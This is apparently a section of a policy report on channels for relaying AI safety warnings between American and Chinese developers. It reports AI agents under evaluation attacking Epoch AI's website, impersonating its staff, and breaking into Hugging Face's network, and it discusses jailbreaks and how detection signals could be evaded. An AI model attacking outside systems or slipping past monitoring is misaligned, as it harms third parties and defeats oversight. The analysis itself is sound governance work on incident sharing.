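Secure intake is the easiest part, since it would take only ordinary engineering work to keep private reports in a separate database. The AI Incident Database (AIID) would need that separation because its current system is built around public information. Its submission form starts with a field for a public web address, and its *Apps and Summaries* page links to a view of submissions still under review. Agarwal and Nene found that AIID released a copy of its data every week. The website also counts the incidents involving each company. If private reports sat in the same system, a company's total might rise with no new published incident to explain it, and a rival could guess that a private report involved that company.

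Staffing would be harder. AIID's two editors specialise in judging sources and wording disputed claims carefully. A relay handling message A, the warning about a flaw that defeats most leading models' safeguards, would need people who can test the flaw on several models at short notice and whom competing companies trust with the result. The Responsible AI Collaborative would have to find the money to hire and vet them.

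The Collaborative can also offer little legal protection. The OECD has some immunity from national courts, but the Collaborative is an American charity, and a court could probably order it to hand over a confidential report. A company's lawyers would see such a report as a second copy of a damaging document, held by an organisation whose purpose is to publicise AI failures.

Companies would need a reason to take that risk. Kolt and colleagues propose reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute safety information receive it from others. AIID can't offer this today because it makes all its reports public. A private tier could, but its first members would get little in return because it would hold few reports. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues for reporting because, without good official statistics, the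 public will blame responsible companies for harm that the worst one causes. That is a reason to publish figures, but it gives companies little reason to share confidential warnings.

Taking confidential reports could also damage the public database. Suppose a developer tells AIID in confidence that its agents broke into a hospital's network, and a week later a newspaper reports the attack without naming the developer. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to name a developer that no source identifies, so the editor would have to leave the name out of the public entry despite knowing it. Readers who found out would wonder what else AIID had left out, and companies would worry that an editor might someday reveal the name. Using separate staff for confidential reports would reduce the problem, but AIID would then be contributing little more than its name and methods to the private tier.

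Those methods could help a relay. When the editors do not know a developer's name, they can use a general label such as "large language model developers", and a relay could use the same labels to hide the name of a sender it knows. The variant rule would help staff decide whether two companies had reported the same fault. The "known" and "potential" marks from Goals, Methods, and Failures suit a first warning, when the cause is still uncertain. Paeth and colleagues argue that missing facts are unavoidable in incident reporting, even when the law requires reports, and AIID's editors have more practice than most at working around them.

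AIID's other advantage is its independence from laboratories and governments. A Chinese company can already read it, submit to it and subscribe to its notifications without the Chinese government joining anything. It is less certain that the company would trust AIID with confidential information. The funders named above are American, one board member has worked in defence and intelligence, and another does research in support of a US government standards agency. These ties don't show that the US government influences AIID, but a cautious lawyer at a Chinese company would probably treat it as an American organisation.

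### The two test messages

A developer with message A would have to publish something before it could submit anything to AIID. If it published a vague description, the editors would probably list an issue of little use to other developers. If it published the full phrasing, attackers could use it whether or not AIID listed it. Either way, the review takes time. In mid-November, AIID listed a bus accident five days after it happened and a romance scam more than ten weeks after a Taiwanese news agency had covered the indictments.

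Message B is a warning that agents under evaluation have attacked an outside organisation, and Incident 1828 is a real example. In late October 2026, agents undergoing safety tests by a firm called Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch published an account, and AIID listed the incident in mid-November. Epoch did not name the models or their developers because it had not verified which were involved.

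The account worked as a public warning, though two weeks or more after the event, because a Chinese laboratory could read it and check its own tests for the same behaviour. But the account reached AIID only because the target chose to publish. If Trajectory had wanted to alert other testers privately in October, AIID could not have passed the message on.

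## Could the G7 Hiroshima reporting framework include Chinese developers?

Companies based in China are not eligible to submit reports under the Hiroshima framework. Developers write these reports themselves, whereas the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database rely on what others have already published. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have each submitted two reports. The OECD publishes the reports in full, but they describe a company's safety practices and don't have to mention any incidents. Admitting Chinese developers would not make the framework a channel for sharing incident information, though it might help developers in the US and China find out whom to contact.

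### The code and the questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct that October. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions for developers, including testing for risks before release, watching for misuse afterwards, publishing what their systems can and cannot do, guarding their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

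Action 4 of the code comes close to describing a relay. Developers should share information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with one another, and with governments, civil society and academia. That would cover message A, the warning about a flaw that defeats most leading models' safeguards, and message B, the warning that agents under evaluation have attacked an outside company. But the code provides no channel or deadline for such warnings, and its only rule on confidentiality is a line about protecting intellectual property.

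In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who follows the code. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, 20 organisations in 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer. The final version had 39 questions under seven headings.

A few of these questions concern incidents. On the OECD's launch form (OECD, 2025), a developer states whether it uses other organisations' incident reports to identify risks, whether it keeps records of how it handled incidents, and how it shares information about vulnerabilities and incidents. A company could answer the last question by saying that it promptly notifies affected parties, without disclosing what had gone wrong or how often.

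Some answers are even shorter. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers a question about how the company classifies AI risks by referring readers to a section of its website. The website may well have the details, but Anthropic can change it at any time without changing the report on the OECD's site.

### Who has reported

The framework opened in February 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. There were 25 reports by the end of the year.

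The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. The new form is simpler, covers AI agents, and has separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them. The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and asked for reports by 1 September. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, and will accept more until 15 January 2027 for its next full analysis.

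According to the OECD's public list, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI submitted reports in 2026, and Google probably did too. Amazon and Mistral had not done so by late November, although Amazon had submitted a report in October 2025. Meta, xAI and organisations from China and Singapore are absent from the list in both years. The list does include Paris's public transport operator and a South Korean preparatory school, so many participants would have little to send through a relay between frontier developers.

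The OECD has begun to publish findings from the new reports. Its *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those have specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight of the 26 described assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model itself, though some of the other 18 may do such assessments without having mentioned them. Tests of the model alone would probably miss weaknesses like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents misused third-party software on the company's network.

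OpenAI's 2026 report is listed under the third quarter, when the break-in happened. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* presents the questions as covering "practices and policies", so OpenAI could have answered them all without describing the break-in.

### How useful are the reports?

In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 reports for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They also interviewed people who had designed or used the framework and ran a survey that drew 110 responses. They concluded that reporting was worthwhile for the companies themselves, because filling in the form can help staff settle who is responsible for what and notice gaps in their policies. Business customers can also use the reports to see how a supplier handles risk.

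Comparing one company with another was much harder. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Few gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. Bogen and colleagues also suspected that developers under heavy public scrutiny, which were best able to give detail, sometimes gave less.

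The survey respondents came largely from mailing lists and social media, so they may not be typical. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all submitted reports and also donate to Brookings, but the review criticizes large developers, which suggests that the donations had little influence on it.

Version 2.0 partly solves the problem by adding tick boxes to several questions, so the OECD can count how many organisations report a practice. The OECD still cannot tell whether the practice works. Under its rules, the secretariat checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but does not assess whether the answers are true.

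Organisations must renew their reports every 12 months, and the OECD can delist any that let a report lapse or act inconsistently with what they reported. The deadline seems flexible, since OpenAI's two reports appeared more than 17 months apart, though the arrival of version 2.0 in between may explain the delay.

### Can a company based in China take part?

To submit a report, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, which rules out DeepSeek, Moonshot and every other developer based there.

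The OECD has probably kept the rule that participants must be based in an eligible jurisdiction, although it now describes the framework as open to organisations "across the AI value chain". The questions and answers in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* kept both that requirement and the check by the secretariat, and the launch announcement in May did not mention any change.

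A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore might be eligible, because Singapore has adhered to the Recommendation and the rules do not define "based in" or mention ownership. The rules also seem to let a subsidiary report separately from its parent, since the Canadian company TELUS and its subsidiary TELUS Digital each submitted a report in 2025.

However, the subsidiary would have to vouch for its answers, and the people who train the models and investigate incidents would probably be in China. A report that described only the subsidiary's own office could be accurate but useless. If the parent company wrote the report and submitted it under the subsidiary's Singapore address, the OECD could delist it for coming from an ineligible organisation.

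The eligibility rule also excludes some of the framework's supporters. Japan runs a Friends Group of governments that back the Hiroshima process, which had grown to 66 countries and regions by March 2026. When Bogen and colleagues wrote their review, organisations from 13 member countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, could not submit reports. They proposed opening reporting to organisations from every country in the group. China has not joined the group, so this change would not make Chinese developers eligible, but it would be easier for the OECD to relax the rule again once it had done so for countries such as Nigeria.

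### What would happen to messages A and B?

A developer that put message A in its report would be publishing a working attack. The OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential and sensitive information, but it does not screen or redact reports before they go online. If an employee included the message by mistake, nobody at the OECD would be responsible for catching it.

The OECD may ask an organisation for supporting information that it will not publish. This is the only private exchange in the framework, and it is unsuitable for warnings because the OECD has to ask first. The rules also do not provide for sharing the information with other developers.

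Message B could appear in a report without doing much harm. A developer might write that its agents had once left a test environment, and that it now removes unsolvable tasks and watches long runs more closely. Developers in China could read this as easily as anyone else, but they would get it late. The reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026 all have a publication date of 2 October, so publication apparently took about three months for some of them. The framework also has no way to alert the developers who most need to read a particular answer.

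### A public list of safety contacts

The framework might be better suited to a smaller task, such as publishing a list of each developer's safety contact and procedure for handling incidents. Before a developer can send a private warning to a competitor, it has to know who will read it and what they will do with it. Full publication rules out message A but would suit this list.

Such a list might have saved some time in July, when Hugging Face did not know whose model had broken in. Hugging Face could have sent one short query to the safety contact at every large developer. It might still have had to wait for an answer, because OpenAI's security staff had not yet linked the attack to the company's agents.

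The 2025 form already had questions on which a list could build:

| What developers already describe | What the list would need |
|---|---|
| Whether outsiders can report risks, incidents or vulnerabilities to them | A monitored address, an encryption key, and the languages and hours that staff cover |
| Whether they document how they dealt with incidents | How soon they acknowledge a warning, and who can read the record |
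| How they share information about vulnerabilities and incidents | Which kinds of warning they send to competitors |
| Whether they share incident information with other parties or the public | Whether they pass incoming warnings to a government, and which one |

Annual updates would be too slow because a contact may leave the company between them. But the OECD can already request extra submissions during the year, and Bogen and colleagues suggest tying updates to events such as a major incident. The secretariat already checks that links work, and it could also send each address a test message and record how long the reply takes.

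Companies do not currently make this information easy to find. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared how developers report serious incidents (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). It found no information about a reporting framework for Google DeepMind, only a stated aim to share information with governments if a model posed a serious risk to the public that the company had not mitigated. Google had answered the OECD's questions about incidents seven months earlier, so either its answers were too general to count or the institute's researchers did not use them.

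### What the G7 and Beijing would have to accept

The simplest way to include Chinese developers would be to separate the contact list from the rest of the framework, because a bare list of contacts would give everyone less to argue about. Currently, an organisation that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire appears under the "HAIP Brand", with its name and logo on the OECD's website. The OECD states that this is not an endorsement, but the United States accuses several Chinese developers of copying American models and would be unlikely to want their logos there. It could also use the delisting rule to argue that a company had broken its promise to respect intellectual property.

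G7 governments would still have to let an institution they support help Chinese companies reach American ones. They have shown some interest in a broader framework. According to the OECD, ministers and heads of delegation at a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI named the framework's scope and participation among their priorities, but they were probably thinking of small businesses and friendly countries.

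Beijing would have difficulty with the code itself. Its preamble commits organisations to respect human rights, due process and democracy, and tells them not to develop systems that "undermine democratic values". A Chinese developer that signed up would be endorsing a G7 text that its government did not help write. China did endorse the G20's AI principles, and several Chinese developers have made safety commitments at home, so Beijing may object more to the G7's authorship and the language about democracy than to the safety measures. A contact list that did not require endorsing the code would avoid the problem.

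Beijing would also have to let foreign competitors write directly to the safety staff of its leading AI companies. Those companies would have to disclose which authorities see the warnings they receive, and American developers may also be reluctant to disclose this.

If the governments refused, someone else could keep the list. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' procedures without relying on the OECD's eligibility rules. Chinese developers could also publish their own answers to the OECD's questions, which are available as a blank Word document. The OECD estimated that the pilot version would take three to four hours to complete. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80 per cent of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that the European Union's AI rules also cover, so companies that sell AI in Europe may already have much of the material.

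## Could the Frontier Model Forum share information with Chinese developers?

The Frontier Model Forum is the only one of the four arrangements that already passes confidential safety information between competing AI developers. Its members agreed in March 2025 to tell each other about flaws, attacks and dangerous capabilities. But all six members are American companies, and some of them also use the Forum to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. A relay to Chinese developers would have to serve companies that the Forum's members treat as a threat.

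### Who runs and pays for the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations, but it does not lobby. Its member companies fund it through fees. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its income as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, so it must be small.

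Chris Meserole, the executive director, leads the Forum, and a board with one representative from each member oversees it. When the annual report came out in December 2025, the board included OpenAI's head of national security policy and senior policy staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. An earlier version of the Forum's *Our mission* also promised a global advisory board with leaders from across the AI field, but the current version doesn't mention one. A Chinese developer that objected to how the Forum had treated it could complain only to its American competitors.

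### What members share, and what they may do with it

The Frontier Model Forum and its members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out the scope of the agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had already tried a simpler form of sharing, helping Anthropic and OpenAI notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on malicious use of its models.

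The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a frontier model without permission or to manipulate it. Members may share the names of suspected attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
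- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The information has to concern risks specific to the most advanced models, so a deepfake scam or a biased hiring tool would presumably be out of scope.

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum also listed nine covered uses, the purposes for which a recipient may use the information it receives. The right-hand column below adds the objection an American company might raise if the recipient were a Chinese competitor.

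| Covered use | What the recipient may do | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection systems and build up profiles of attackers | The profile might describe the recipient |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, including with synthetic data | The same data might make the model better at other things |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats | Few |
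| Model evaluations | Design tests for safety and security risks | A test for a dangerous ability also measures progress towards it |
| Safeguards | Improve defences against known methods of attack | The recipient learns the attack too |
| Safety research | Advance research and enable independent evaluations | The category is broad enough to cover a lot of ordinary research |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures | Few |
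| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse | The recipient learns how to avoid being spotted |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems | Other companies may still have the same weakness |

Most of the nine descriptions limit use of the shared information to safety and security. That may be enough among six companies that work together regularly. It would be much harder to tell whether a lab in Beijing had used a safety dataset to make its model safer or more capable, since one training run can do both.

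The Forum has built what it calls a "legal and technical architecture" to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not published the agreement or explained how the system works, so outsiders don't know whether a member can send a warning anonymously, whether the Forum's staff read it, how long recipients may keep it, or what happens to a company that misuses it. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that finds a flaw doesn't have to tell the others.

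### What has the agreement achieved?

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate user or an attacker. For example, a nurse might ask how a virus spreads, but so might someone planning to release one. In May the Forum added that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

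These claims are plausible, but nobody outside the Forum can check them. The Forum gives no count of warnings, no response times and no example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it. The Forum's standing page on the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists only three updates, the latest from May 2026. The clearest outside evidence that companies use the Forum to exchange sensitive information is Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). It relied on anonymous sources and described companies using the Forum against Chinese competitors.

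Even if the Forum's account is accurate, its members have advantages that a relay would lack. They are all based in one country, have worked together on other projects since 2023 or 2024, and can sue each other in the same courts.

### How the agreement would handle messages A and B

Message A, the warning about a flaw that defeats most leading models' safeguards, fits the agreement well. The Forum lists jailbreaks as its first example of a vulnerability, and members have already exchanged collections of them. The Forum tries to connect the technical teams that work on each risk, so the people who receive the warning should understand it quickly. The sender would have little anonymity even if the system allowed anonymous warnings, because each recipient could narrow the source to five companies.

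No Chinese developer would receive the warning, which would leave some American products exposed. In March 2026 the maker of Cursor, an American coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. The company's co-founder later admitted that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that other prominent American developers build products on Chinese models. If Moonshot never hears about a flaw in its model, the companies that build on that model may not hear about it either.

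Moonshot would have a similar problem if its own testers found the flaw first. The Forum publishes a general email address but has not described a procedure for receiving warnings from non-members.

Message B, the warning that agents under evaluation have attacked an outside company, fits the Forum's categories less well. The "threats" category covers attacks on models, but in this case the models carried out the attack. A member could file the warning under capabilities of concern, which include both cyberattacks and autonomy. However, other developers mostly need to know the conditions that led to the attack, such as unsolvable tasks and long runs, which are not capabilities. The Forum would probably accept the message anyway, since preparing for incidents is one of the nine covered uses, but an explicit category for incidents would remove the doubt.

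Neither OpenAI nor the Frontier Model Forum has announced any warning from OpenAI to its fellow members through the Forum in July. The Forum's *Publications* list had nothing on the break-in as of September, though a private warning would not appear there. OpenAI could not have used the agreement to warn Hugging Face, which is not a member.

### Plans to include more companies

In February the Forum announced that it would pilot information sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and it was still working on this in May. On 4 June its director, Chris Meserole, told a Congressional subcommittee that the Forum had six members, the same six as in 2024 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). As of September, the Forum's news list named no new member or pilot partner. A pilot could be running in private, but there is no public sign that the Forum has considered a Chinese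 company as a member or pilot partner.

The Frontier Model Forum's published rules do not exclude Chinese developers. A 2024 version of its *Membership* page sets no condition about nationality, but requires members to be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. For membership, the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can be several months behind the leaders and still qualify. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) argued in July that Chinese companies release their models at around the same time as comparable American ones and lead in some abilities. The ministry is not a neutral source, but the best Chinese developers would almost certainly meet the Forum's requirement.

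The safety conditions leave more room for argument. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. Its internal reviews must be able to delay or stop a release, and it must support outside evaluations and research. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help to fund them for at least three years. A Chinese company with a serious safety programme could argue that it meets these conditions, but the board might not accept the argument, largely because of distillation.

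### The distillation dispute

Companies often distil their own models, training a new model on an existing one's answers to get a smaller, cheaper version. American developers object when competitors distil their models in breach of the terms of service, often through fake accounts, and call this adversarial distillation.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation the same day. Six weeks later Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. Sharing makes sense for them because someone who spreads questions over thousands of accounts may look like many ordinary customers to each company, but the same payment details or strange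 questions might turn up at all three.

The US government has taken the companies' side. In April, a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, called for companies and government to share more information about distillation. In September, a US advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking capabilities from American models, according to Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported on 30 September in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. A relay that left out these six companies would miss much of the Chinese industry.

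Fudan University is only partly right to object that detecting distillation was not part of the Forum's publicly stated agenda. The Forum emphasised weapons and cyberattacks when it announced the agreement, and copying a model's coding skills is mainly a commercial problem. But the "threats" category covers unauthorised access and suspected attackers, which describes fraudulent accounts fairly well. It is not public whether the three companies share this information under the March 2025 agreement or through a separate arrangement.

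Meserole argued in June that distillation is a safety problem because it transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Foreign governments could then use the copies for cyberattacks, and if a developer released a copy openly, so could criminals. The argument is reasonable, though it suits companies that want to protect their revenue. It is also a reason to send Chinese developers more safety information, because if their models do have weaker safeguards, warnings about how safeguards fail would be especially useful to them.

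Beijing rejects the accusations. In April a Foreign Ministry spokesman called them "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In July the Commerce Ministry described American threats of sanctions as "AI hegemonism" and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It repeated in September that distillation is a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. But Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports that the ministry said it was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI with the United States.

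The accusations seem to have some basis. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. It is less clear whether this counts as theft, and Fudan University points out that there is no clear legal precedent. The Chinese counter-accusation that Americans distill Chinese models also has a weakness. The university's example is Composer 2, which Cursor built on weights Moonshot had released for others to use, so Cursor did not need fake accounts.

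The dispute would make a relay difficult even if both sides wanted one. Companies that use the Forum to catch distillation presumably share the signs they use to recognise suspicious accounts. If OpenAI's accusation is true and Moonshot received these signs, it could immediately change its methods to avoid detection. Chinese companies would also worry about reporting a flaw with a transcript in which their model happens to call itself Claude, because the American recipients might focus on that possible sign of distillation rather than on the flaw.

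### Three ways to include Chinese developers

Full membership would be the hardest to arrange. If the Forum kept its present structure, a Chinese member would sit on the board beside companies that accuse Chinese developers of theft. It would presumably also join the information-sharing agreement, as every current member has. Meserole describes that agreement as a "side agreement", which suggests that the Forum could admit a company to its workshops without showing it confidential warnings. But then the company would be paying three years of fees without getting the most useful part of membership.

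American industry bodies do admit Chinese companies when the work is less sensitive. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which maintains open technical standards for AI agents and has more than 300 members, announced that Ant Group had joined as a Gold Member. Ant is a Chinese payments company affiliated with Alibaba, which the US government had accused of distillation a month earlier.

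Open standards are easier to share, because Ant could read them without joining and the other members reveal no secrets by letting it in. The Forum could still do something similar with its public work. In July it published a brief on testing models in several languages for weapons and cyber risks, and Chinese developers could probably help with this work without seeing anyone's confidential warnings. Working together would also let staff on both sides get to know each other before they had anything urgent to discuss.

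A separate agreement with non-members would be closer to the Forum's existing plans. It could leave out the "threats" category and allow only uses that repair or protect the recipient's own systems, such as safeguards, incident response and vulnerability assessments. A Chinese company could then receive message A without learning how American companies catch fake accounts. The Forum could stop sending warnings if the company misused one, but only after discovering the misuse.

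The companies' lawyers would probably also object to this. Meserole has asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and a contract with a Chinese developer would complicate both issues. The Forum will probably start its pilot with an easier partner, such as xAI, which is American and, according to the US advisory, has also been a victim of distillation.

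The remaining option is an intermediary. The Forum would not change its agreement, and a member that wanted to warn Chinese developers would send a version of the warning to an independent organisation. That organisation would remove the sender's name, check that the warning did not contain a working attack, and pass it to a Chinese counterpart for distribution. Questions and warnings from China would go through the same two organisations. OpenAI and Moonshot would not need a contract with each other, and information about distillation would never be shared this way.

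This would be slower than a direct exchange, and an unrepaired flaw could leak from any of the extra organisations. The Forum's members would also have less control over who read the warning. They could reduce the risk by starting with messages like B, which are safer to share. The agreement might forbid members to pass on what they receive from each other, but a company could probably still share its own discoveries.

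An intermediary seems the most realistic of the three because it would require the fewest changes at the Forum. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships is faster than creating institutions from scratch. He was talking about American channels, but the same is true of an intermediary's work on the American side, because the Forum has already handled the legal work for its members and connected their technical teams. The Forum has no comparable relationships in China, so an intermediary would have to build them.

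### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are also planning an AI standards body. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

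*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned body that the companies modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokerage firms. FINRA answers to a government agency, but the new authority would have no government oversight. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the accreditation of outside auditors. How it would enforce them is still unknown.

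The Forum's agreement has no category for incidents. The authority could fill this gap by defining what counts as an incident and what a report should contain, and the Forum's members could then use the same definitions for message B. But the Forum cautioned in its May brief that mandatory reporting might discourage companies from warning other members if doing so also obliged them to file a report.

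The new authority might also draw money and attention away from the Forum, since the same three companies would be supporting both. It might not cover the same developers, either. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, an account of the plan on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be part of the first round of assessments, though they could come under the authority's standards later if their models became capable enough. Until then, OpenAI would still tell Meta about a jailbreak through the Forum.

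The authority's founders have not settled who can join. Taken literally, a capability threshold would include the best Chinese models, but it is hard to imagine Moonshot submitting to inspection by a body that OpenAI helped set up. Moonshot could more easily accept published standards. If the authority made its incident form public, Chinese developers could use it for their own warnings without joining.

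## What could a Chinese developer send, and whom would it have to tell?

A Chinese developer could probably send an American competitor most of message B, the warning that agents under evaluation have attacked an outside company. Message A, the warning about a flaw that defeats most leading models' safeguards, would be harder to send. It is unsettled whether China's rules on software vulnerabilities cover faults in how a model behaves. If they cover this flaw, the developer must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days, and may describe it abroad only to the company whose product has it. A Chinese company that received message A from the United States would then face the same deadline.

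### Who could run the Chinese end?

China has no independent counterpart to the Frontier Model Forum. The closest body is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which MIIT guides, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, runs the alliance's secretariat, so a company that shared confidential information with the alliance would be giving it to the ministry's own staff.

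The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutions, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, with its address at Tsinghua University. It launched in February 2025, mainly to represent China in international discussions. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that it had no dedicated staff or budget. An American intermediary could easily contact it, but someone would have to pay for the experts who sort and check warnings.

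Shanghai AI Laboratory could supply some of those experts. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls Concordia the most active connector between the two countries' safety communities in unofficial talks. But Concordia has no authority over developers, and Chinese reporting rules would apply to it too.

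The Chinese institutions that routinely receive unpublished reports of flaws are state vulnerability databases:

| Body | Who controls it | Does it take confidential reports from companies? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Industry Alliance | MIIT, through CAICT | No known channel |
| CnAISDA | Its member institutions, with government backing | No known channel |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | No known channel, though it tests models |
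| Concordia AI | Its own management | No known channel |
| National Vulnerability Database (NVDB) | MIIT | Yes, and it passes them to the police and the national emergency response centre |
| China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD) | The emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC | Yes, and it shares them with technical partners |
| National Information Security Vulnerability Database (CNNVD) | Ministry of State Security | Yes, including from 151 partner companies |

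These databases already handle some AI flaws. In April 2026 the CNNVD reported a surge of AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days, according to Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). But none of the three is a database of AI incidents, and China seems to have no well-known equivalent of the AI Incident Database.

The Asia Society argues that the Chinese bodies with the expertise to test models are separate from those with authority. A Chinese intermediary would probably need both a laboratory to check warnings and a ministry willing to let it do so.

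### What Chinese developers have promised

Seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), including Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu (now also known as Z.AI). They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose their models' limits and research new risks. Moonshot and StepFun are not on the list of first signatories.

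They did not promise to warn one another. The closest commitment was to "identify and report" weaknesses in their infrastructure, and it named no recipient. In July 2025 CnAISDA launched an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, which added a promise to exchange experience and best practice in managing risks internationally. Sharing the lessons of message B would fit that promise well. But the promise has no deadline or confidentiality rules, so it would not help a company decide what to do on the day of an incident.

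Fewer Chinese companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the international promises made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at the time, although the organisers had approached others. MLex (2025) reported that the British government's updated list in February 2025 included more Chinese companies, among them MiniMax. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks and define which risks they would not accept. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their promises, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

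Chinese developers also publish little about their safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests in private, and the count includes old models. A private relay might suit developers that are reluctant to publish, if they trust it.

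### Chinese arguments for sharing

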